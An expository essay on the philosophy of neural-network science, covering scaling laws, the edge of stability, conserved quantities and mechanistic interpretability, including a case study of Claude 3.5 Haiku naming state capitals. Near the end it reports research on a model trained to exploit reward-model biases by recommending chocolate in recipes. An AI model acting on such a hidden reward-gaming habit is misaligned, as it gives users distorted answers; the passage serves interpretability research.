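For a collection of simple stories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. The predicted exponent for Wikipedia articles is 0.141. Ten times as much text should cut the loss above the floor by about 35% for the stories and 28% for Wikipedia. Results from the networks that Cagnetta and colleagues trained agreed well with both predictions. However, these networks could only use links between tokens up to a few tens of tokens apart, while large commercial models process more than 100,000 tokens at once. The team also had to use trained language models to estimate γ, so the prediction is not entirely independent of networks, although several kinds of model gave similar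 values.

By contrast, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text. They attribute an exponent of one third to softmax, the function that turns a language model's outputs into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident, the gradients shrink and learning slows according to a fixed power law. The data and design details would then affect only the constants that multiply the power laws. As evidence they cite the Chinchilla exponent for data, which Hoffmann's team put at 0.28 and a replication at 0.37. Both are fairly close to one third, but the replication analysed a reconstruction of the same measurements, so the gap also shows how much an exponent depends on the fitting method.

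The two theories may partly describe different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited by the amount of text, while Liu and Gore consider models that see new text at every step and are limited by the number of steps. If both are right, the exponent for data depends on which limit applies.

Scaling laws are not mathematical truths, since the loss could have followed some other curve. They do well by Woodward's standard of invariance under intervention. Kaplan and colleagues changed the size of the model themselves and saw the loss change as the equation predicts, whereas Kleiber's law was fitted to differences among existing species. The invariance is limited, though. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually hold the design and the data fixed when they fit these laws, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a scaling law a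 local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

How contingent the exponents are depends on which explanation is correct. They depend on how people happen to write if they come from the statistics of text, and on a choice that engineers could change if they come from softmax. If the law were restricted to networks that use softmax on predictable text, it might follow from mathematics, much as Mendel's law could have become a statement of chemistry once its conditions were exact.

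### The edge of stability

The second candidate concerns curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight changes. Suppose that the loss for a single weight w is

L = ½aw²

The slope is aw, the curvature is a, and the lowest point is at w = 0. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w(new) = w − η · aw = (1 − ηa)w

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive curvature means that

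a < 2/η

If η is 0.1, the limit is 20. With a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, and a weight that starts at 1 goes to −0.9, 0.81, −0.73, shrinking toward zero. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and the weight goes to −1.1, 1.21, −1.33, moving further from zero with each step.

In a network with many weights, the curvature differs from one direction to another. Researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) studied full-batch training, which computes each step from all the training examples at once. They found that the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value for most of the remaining training. This is surprising because one would expect training to fail if the sharpness went above 2/η, and to work best well below it.

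In one of their networks η was 0.01, so the limit was 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, just as in the example with one weight, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. But then it fell again, unevenly, and training succeeded. Alex Damian and colleagues later explained why, as Simon and colleagues describe. The loss of a real network is not exactly quadratic, and the swings push the weights toward flatter regions. The sharpness drops, the swings die down, and the sharpness can rise again.

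Cohen and colleagues also cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, and the sharpness immediately began to rise from 200 toward the new limit of 300. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the relation between learning rate and sharpness still held after it. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of one image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009, which Cohen and colleagues found unreasonably slow.

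The tendency for sharpness to rise during training has exceptions. The rise is smaller in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and sharpness tends to drop at the end of training with the loss that most classifiers use. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the rise happens only under certain combinations of initial sharpness and learning rate.

A more serious limitation is that developers rarely use full-batch training. They compute each step from a small batch of examples, and *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that the ordinary sharpness then need not settle near 2/η, because every batch has its own curvature. Researchers have proposed a different measure for this case, batch sharpness. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight, has a different limit again. According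 to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), a suitably rescaled sharpness settles at

(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ is the weight that Adam gives to earlier gradients. If β₁ is 0.9, this is 19 times the ordinary limit. Whether large language models usually train at some such edge is the subject of recent work, including *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) and *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026).

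Like the Hardy–Weinberg law, the edge of stability combines mathematics with an empirical claim. The threshold follows from algebra and has no exceptions for a quadratic loss. Experiments show that real networks climb to it under many designs and learning rates, but not under all ways of training. Theorists have proved that the climb occurs in some simplified networks, but Simon and colleagues list its cause in realistic ones as an open problem.

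### Conserved quantities

In physics, Noether's theorem connects symmetries to conservation laws. For example, energy stays constant because the laws of motion are the same at all times. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) proves a similar theorem for neural networks, where a symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same.

The tiny network that multiplies its input by u and then by v has such a symmetry. Doubling u and halving v makes no difference, because the loss depends only on the product uv. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to this product. If training moves the weights continuously downhill instead of in steps, then

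du/dt = −gv and dv/dt = −gu

and therefore

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2guv + 2guv = 0

So u² − v² never changes, whatever the data are. A network that starts with u = 1 and v = 6 keeps the value −35. If the desired product is 7, it must end at about u = 1.16 and v = 6.03. A network that starts with u = 2 and v = 3 keeps the value −5 and ends at about u = 2.22 and v = 3.15. The product goes from 6 to 7 in both networks, but their final weights differ because their initial weights gave different values of u² − v².

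Continuous training is called gradient flow, and no computer carries it out exactly. Real training takes steps of finite size, and each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g². With a learning rate η of 0.01 and a loss of (uv − 7)², the first step takes the first network from −35 to −34.986. The error is small because it depends on the square of the learning rate, as *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) also finds for two-layer networks of this simple kind. Such errors can add up over a long training run. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and therefore shrinks u² − v² too.

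Larger networks have many such symmetries. For example, if a layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, multiplying all the weights before it by the same number doesn't change the network's output, and gradient flow conserves the sum of the squares of those weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) leaves open whether every conserved quantity comes from a known symmetry.

These are the most law-like of the three candidates in form, since they are exact and hold for any data, but they are theorems. Sober would accept them as laws, as he does Fisher's theorem, while Beatty would assign them to mathematics. They hold only approximately for networks that people actually train, and their accuracy depends on the learning rate and other settings. They also don't determine what a network learns. The conserved value of −35 restricts the values the weights can take, but it is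 the same whether the network is learning to output 7 or 70.

### What the laws leave open about a particular model

A developer who knows a model's size and training data can often predict its loss, but people usually care more about what the model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

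The details of measurement also mattered. In one comparison of two collections of training text, which one was better for a question-answering task depended on whether the team measured the loss on web pages or on computer code. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, although the studies shared some training text. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make such predictions more reliable.

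There is some evidence that language models' abilities can be predicted to some extent. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts a language model's future accuracy on a task from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. The network does the job that Mitchell assigns to pragmatic laws, but nobody can write down the law it uses, and it requires the model's earlier results on the task.

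The loss is a poor guide to abilities partly because it is an average over every token. Suppose a new skill cuts the loss on the relevant tokens from 5 to 0, but only one token in 10,000 requires it. The average falls by 0.0005, which would be very hard to notice on a scaling curve. Baherwani and colleagues found such a contrast between loss and ability in the Pythia models. During training, a model's probability of giving the right answer on a task stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next.

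A law might still give the chance that a training run acquires an ability. Zhao and colleagues argue that apparently sudden breakthroughs as models get larger reflect gradual changes in the distribution of results across random seeds. Sober's conditional law would allow a statistical regularity of this kind. It would help someone who trained a hundred models but not determine the result of any single run.

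The regularities reveal even less about how a model works inside. Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with 16 outputs, each depending on three of 16 inputs. The loss fell in sudden steps as a network learned one output after another, and networks with different seeds learned them in different orders. Halfway through training, one network might have learned the first eight outputs and another the last eight, but an equation for the average loss would not distinguish them.

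The LessWrong review's main complaint about the scope of learning mechanics is that it offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues would largely agree, since they leave that task to interpretability and say that their theory should not try to describe everything. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following individual molecules, and the missing detail usually doesn't matter because the molecules are much alike. With a trained network, the details that the average leaves out may include the ability or flaw that someone most wants to know about.

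## Mechanistic explanation of trained neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a particular network reaches its answers, which the loss does not specify. Several philosophers have argued that this work resembles what neurobiologists do when they explain a synapse.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend that researchers study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, since nobody plans what each part of a network will do. Many methods in explainable AI (XAI) explain one decision at a time, for instance by highlighting the pixels that most affected how a network classified a picture. Kästner and Crook think these methods are useful but don't explain how the whole network works. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text and may classify an apple labelled "phone" as a phone.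 Highlighting the pixels shows that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words, which explains the mistake and makes it possible to predict similar ones.

### Taking a network apart and rebuilding it

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes three strategies that biologists use to discover mechanisms. Decomposition breaks a task into simpler operations, localization assigns each operation to a part of the system, and recomposition puts the parts together again in a working model. Rabiza and Kästner and Crook all cite the same success. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues investigated how InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detects curves:

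- For decomposition, they generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers, and sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to, such as lines or curves.
- For localization, they followed the weights backward from the curve detectors to find out which neurons contributed. Simple edge detectors feed into detectors for rough lines, which feed into detectors for lines and slight curves, and these feed into the curve detectors.
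- For recomposition, one of them set the weights of a blank network by hand so that it would carry out the same steps. It responded to test images much as InceptionV1 did.

The team also tested a rival hypothesis, that the neurons recognized a few familiar curved objects rather than curves in general. The neurons responded to artificial curves regardless of colour or fill. The circuit involves more than 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

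Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilt network as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. The rebuilt network is very good evidence that these steps are enough to detect curves, but slightly weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses exactly these steps, since another arrangement might have responded in much the same way.

They hope to explain whole systems. They answer the objection that neuroscientists still do not understand the brain after decades of work by arguing that researchers know every weight of a network, can perform any experiment on it precisely, and can build networks that are easier to study. Rabiza more cautiously notes that the curve detectors are in the early layers of a 22-layer network, and suggests that perhaps the best one can hope for is to explain small, local mechanisms, as neuroscientists do.

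### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose that an explanation in this field has to meet four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, and not about the software around it, such as search tools or the procedure that picks a word from the network's probabilities.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
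- It traces a chain of causes step by step, without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

The third condition excludes explanation by laws. "The rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" would have satisfied Hempel and Oppenheim, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not count it as mechanistic. A mechanistic explanation would be that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. By the same standard, a scaling law does not mechanistically explain why a larger model has a lower loss. The condition also excludes explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". Rabiza gives purpose a larger role and argues that networks are mechanisms partly because their function is to compute. The two views are compatible if a function only identifies what needs explaining and the chain of causes explains it.

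Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to do more than predict the correct output. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activity at each layer. Suppose a machine multiplies 6 by 4 by doubling twice, going from 6 to 12 to 24. Someone who thinks it adds 6 repeatedly will predict the right answer but wrongly expect it to pass through 18.

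A complete record of every multiplication in a network would describe its computation exactly, but people would learn little from it. A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the network, so mechanistic interpretability depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn.

### How a language model gets from Dallas to Austin

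*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might do something like this, or it might have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

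The model's own neurons are hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a replacement model that imitates most of the original's computation using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognizable concept. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, grouped related ones by hand, and calculated how strongly each group affected the others. In the terms of Machamer and colleagues, the resulting mechanism is as follows:

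| Element | In the Dallas example |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | The model continues the sentence with "Austin" |
| Entities | Groups of features for Dallas, Texas, "capital", saying the name of a capital, and saying "Austin" |
| Activities | Groups raise or lower each other's activity and the probability of particular words |
| Organization | Dallas activates Texas, and "capital" activates saying a capital. Texas and saying a capital then jointly activate saying "Austin" |
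| Start and end | The words of the sentence go in, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word |

This diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the team intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model continued with something that was not a capital.

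For the most informative experiment, the team first repeated the analysis with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This result would be very surprising if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The experiment tests the causal role of the Texas features in roughly the same way that silencing and stimulating a touch neuron tests its role in the roundworm's retreat.

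The Dallas features also raise the probability of "Austin" directly, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses this shortcut and two-step reasoning at the same time. They found parallel paths like these for almost every prompt they investigated.

By their own rough estimate, the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are drawn from these successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The analysis also takes the model's attention as given, so it does not explain how the model selects "Dallas" from among the earlier words.

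### Whether mathematical operations are activities

The activities in a synapse, such as binding and diffusing, are physical. But a network's neurons are numbers in a computer's memory, and the computer usually updates thousands of them in one matrix multiplication, without a separate physical part for each. One might therefore doubt that a network has entities and activities.

Rabiza answers that a network's neurons are mathematical abstractions of hardware, and that their operations are ultimately physical events such as changes in voltage. A description of a network deliberately omits these events because the same network can run on very different machines. Rabiza also cites the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who treats even a Turing machine, an idealized computer defined only mathematically, as having parts with functions. Its tape stores symbols and its head reads and writes them,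 and together these parts explain what the machine computes.

Rabiza calls such descriptions mechanism sketches, but by the 2000 account's definitions they are closer to schemata, because engineers already know how to fill in the missing physical details.

This answer seems good enough for a network running on a computer. The numbers in one layer produce those in the next, and changing them changes the output, as the swap from Texas to California did. Nothing comparable happens in an equation on paper. But the hardware sometimes matters. Rabiza notes that a self-driving car might fail because its processor is too slow, which the network's mathematics alone would not explain.

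### Whether features are real parts

It is harder to say whether the entities are real. The features in the Dallas example belong to a replacement model that researchers built, and the researchers' assumptions affect what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a related tool for extracting features, the sparse autoencoder. Its users assume that only a few features are active at a time and that the contributions of these features add up to the network's activity.

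Researchers also choose the number of features. In one Anthropic study that Rabiza describes, the team divided a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and could make the division coarser or finer. In a finer division, a single feature often splits into several narrower ones. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to text about law and government in Texas, a topic that has little to do with the question.

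Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the reality of features with a version of the "no miracles" argument. Many philosophers believe in electrons because it would be a miracle if theories about electrons predicted so much and electrons did not exist. Similarly, if an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts a network's activity at each layer and the results of interventions, the features are probably real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and hold that each network has a single ideal explanation, its "ur-explanation", which researchers are trying to uncover.

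Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no one true way to divide a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. They therefore suggest that feature splitting may not be a problem. In their view, researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and the best division for controlling a model's output may differ from the best one for detecting deception.

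The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's concepts and goals. Williams and colleagues are surely right that different levels of detail suit different purposes. But descriptions at different levels must still be consistent, just as an account of a cell must fit an account of its molecules. If two descriptions at the same level conflict, serving different purposes does not make them both true.

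Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern of activity inside the model (what philosophers call the vehicle) and for what the pattern represents (the content). The swap experiment is strong evidence about the vehicle, since changing the pattern changed the answer. It is less clear whether the content is the state of Texas or only the way people use the word "Texas". Researchers could investigate this by testing what else activates the pattern and how the pattern affects answers to other questions.

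Williams and colleagues think studies of a model's behaviour can supply some of this evidence. The mistakes a model makes in unusual cases can help show which algorithm it uses, although interpretability researchers tend to contrast their work with behavioural research. Williams and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Holtzman and Tan that takes a similar view.

### Whether a network divides into parts at all

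In some systems, each component's behaviour depends so heavily on many others that studying components separately reveals little. Rabiza thinks complex networks are often like this. When they are, researchers may have to explain a network by the overall pattern of its connections.

Kästner and Crook reply that a system can be more or less decomposable, and that we can learn how decomposable networks are only by trying to take them apart. They do not expect functions to correspond to single neurons or layers, since a part may be spread over many neurons. How best to find such parts is still an open problem (Mueller and colleagues 2026, cited by Williams and colleagues).

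The results suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku is partly decomposable. When the model adds two numbers, for example, separate circuits calculate the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. For 47 + 28, one would supply the final 5 and the other an estimate near 75. But Lindsey and colleagues report that even simple answers depend on enormous numbers of interacting features. They could not get satisfying insight for most prompts, perhaps because those computations have no simple parts or because the method misses them.

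### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation. They trained very small networks on logical tasks such as "exclusive or", where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One can compute this in several ways:

- Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Answer 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails.
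- Check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. Answer 1 if either check succeeds.

The two methods always give the same answers but take different steps. If both inputs are 1, both checks succeed in the first method and fail in the second.

One of the networks had two middle layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network, that performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, the activity of a circuit's neurons was consistent with about 536 interpretations in terms of logical steps. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that one of the algorithms predicted. They found 159, with matches for both algorithms. Most of these explanations were incompatible with each other.

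When the size of the middle layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces several known weaknesses of interpretability research to this lack of a unique answer. Explanations that fit the available data equally well can make very different predictions about new data, and small choices of method can determine which explanation a researcher reports.

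This seriously challenges the claim that every network has a single ideal explanation, which we can identify by its successful predictions. In these small networks, incompatible explanations all succeeded, so success did not show that any of them was the one true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could require a closer match with the network's exact activity, but a stricter requirement would bring the explanation closer to the useless record of every multiplication.

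Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. Another is to prefer the simplest circuit, although in their experiments this did not identify a single circuit. A third is to adopt stricter tests, which require an explanation to account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out.

The stricter tests seem the most promising for people who want to know how a network works, because a circuit that can perform a task by itself may not be what the full network relies on. It is unclear how much of the problem carries over to large language models, which are far bigger than these networks but also perform far more tasks. Size alone does not seem to remove it, since Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

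The shortcut from Dallas to Austin does not contradict the path through Texas, because both can operate in the model at once. The Sacramento test strongly supports the claim that some internal state representing Texas affects the answer. It gives less support to the exact boundaries of each group of features in the diagram, because other groupings might also have passed the test.

### From one model to the next

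Many interpretability researchers hope that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls this the universality hypothesis and notes that, if it is true, findings from small models may carry over to the most advanced ones.

Kästner and Crook give two reasons for optimism. Developers increasingly use the same designs, which limits the structures that can arise. They also cite a principle from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, which implies that systems able to perform complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways. The evolutionary simulations support the same idea, since lineages became more alike as selection favoured more traits.

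Lindsey and colleagues claim much less for their own results. They present each case as proof that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and cannot guarantee that it does so elsewhere, even in the same model. The Oakland sentence produced a diagram with the same structure as the Dallas one, which is a modest generalization within one model. The comparisons of random seeds suggest that some kinds of parts recur across models, but not always in the same place.

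A researcher could treat "city → state → capital" as a mechanism schema and look for its parts in a new model. They would have to work out the labels again, but repeating the swap would quickly show whether an intermediate step matters there too. Toxicologists similarly check the most informative stages of a mechanism before extending a result from rats to humans.

### How a network works and why training produced it

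The Dallas circuit explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin", but not why training produced both a two-step path and a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. Rabiza sometimes blurs the distinction between how a network works and how it formed by listing error reduction alongside feature detection as one of the network's activities. Error reduction helps form the network's parts and stops when training stops.

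Researchers can sometimes infer a little about training from the finished network. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that developers had trained to recommend chocolate in recipes, even where it does not belong. The developers had also trained it on data stating that a preference for chocolate was one of many known biases in the systems that score models' answers. When someone asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

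The features for these biases contributed only weakly to that answer. Features for ordinary cooking concepts, such as herbs, pushed the model more strongly toward "chocolate", but suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training gave the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate whenever recipes come up, in addition to a general tendency to satisfy the biases. The experiments support their account of how the finished model works, but their account of how training produced this behavior is a plausible guess, which researchers could test by examining copies of the model saved during training.

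Baherwani and colleagues intervened on training by copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint. Such experiments help explain when and why a mechanism develops. A developer who wants to remove the chocolate habit from one model mainly needs to know which features produce it, but preventing the habit in the next model requires knowing what in training caused it.
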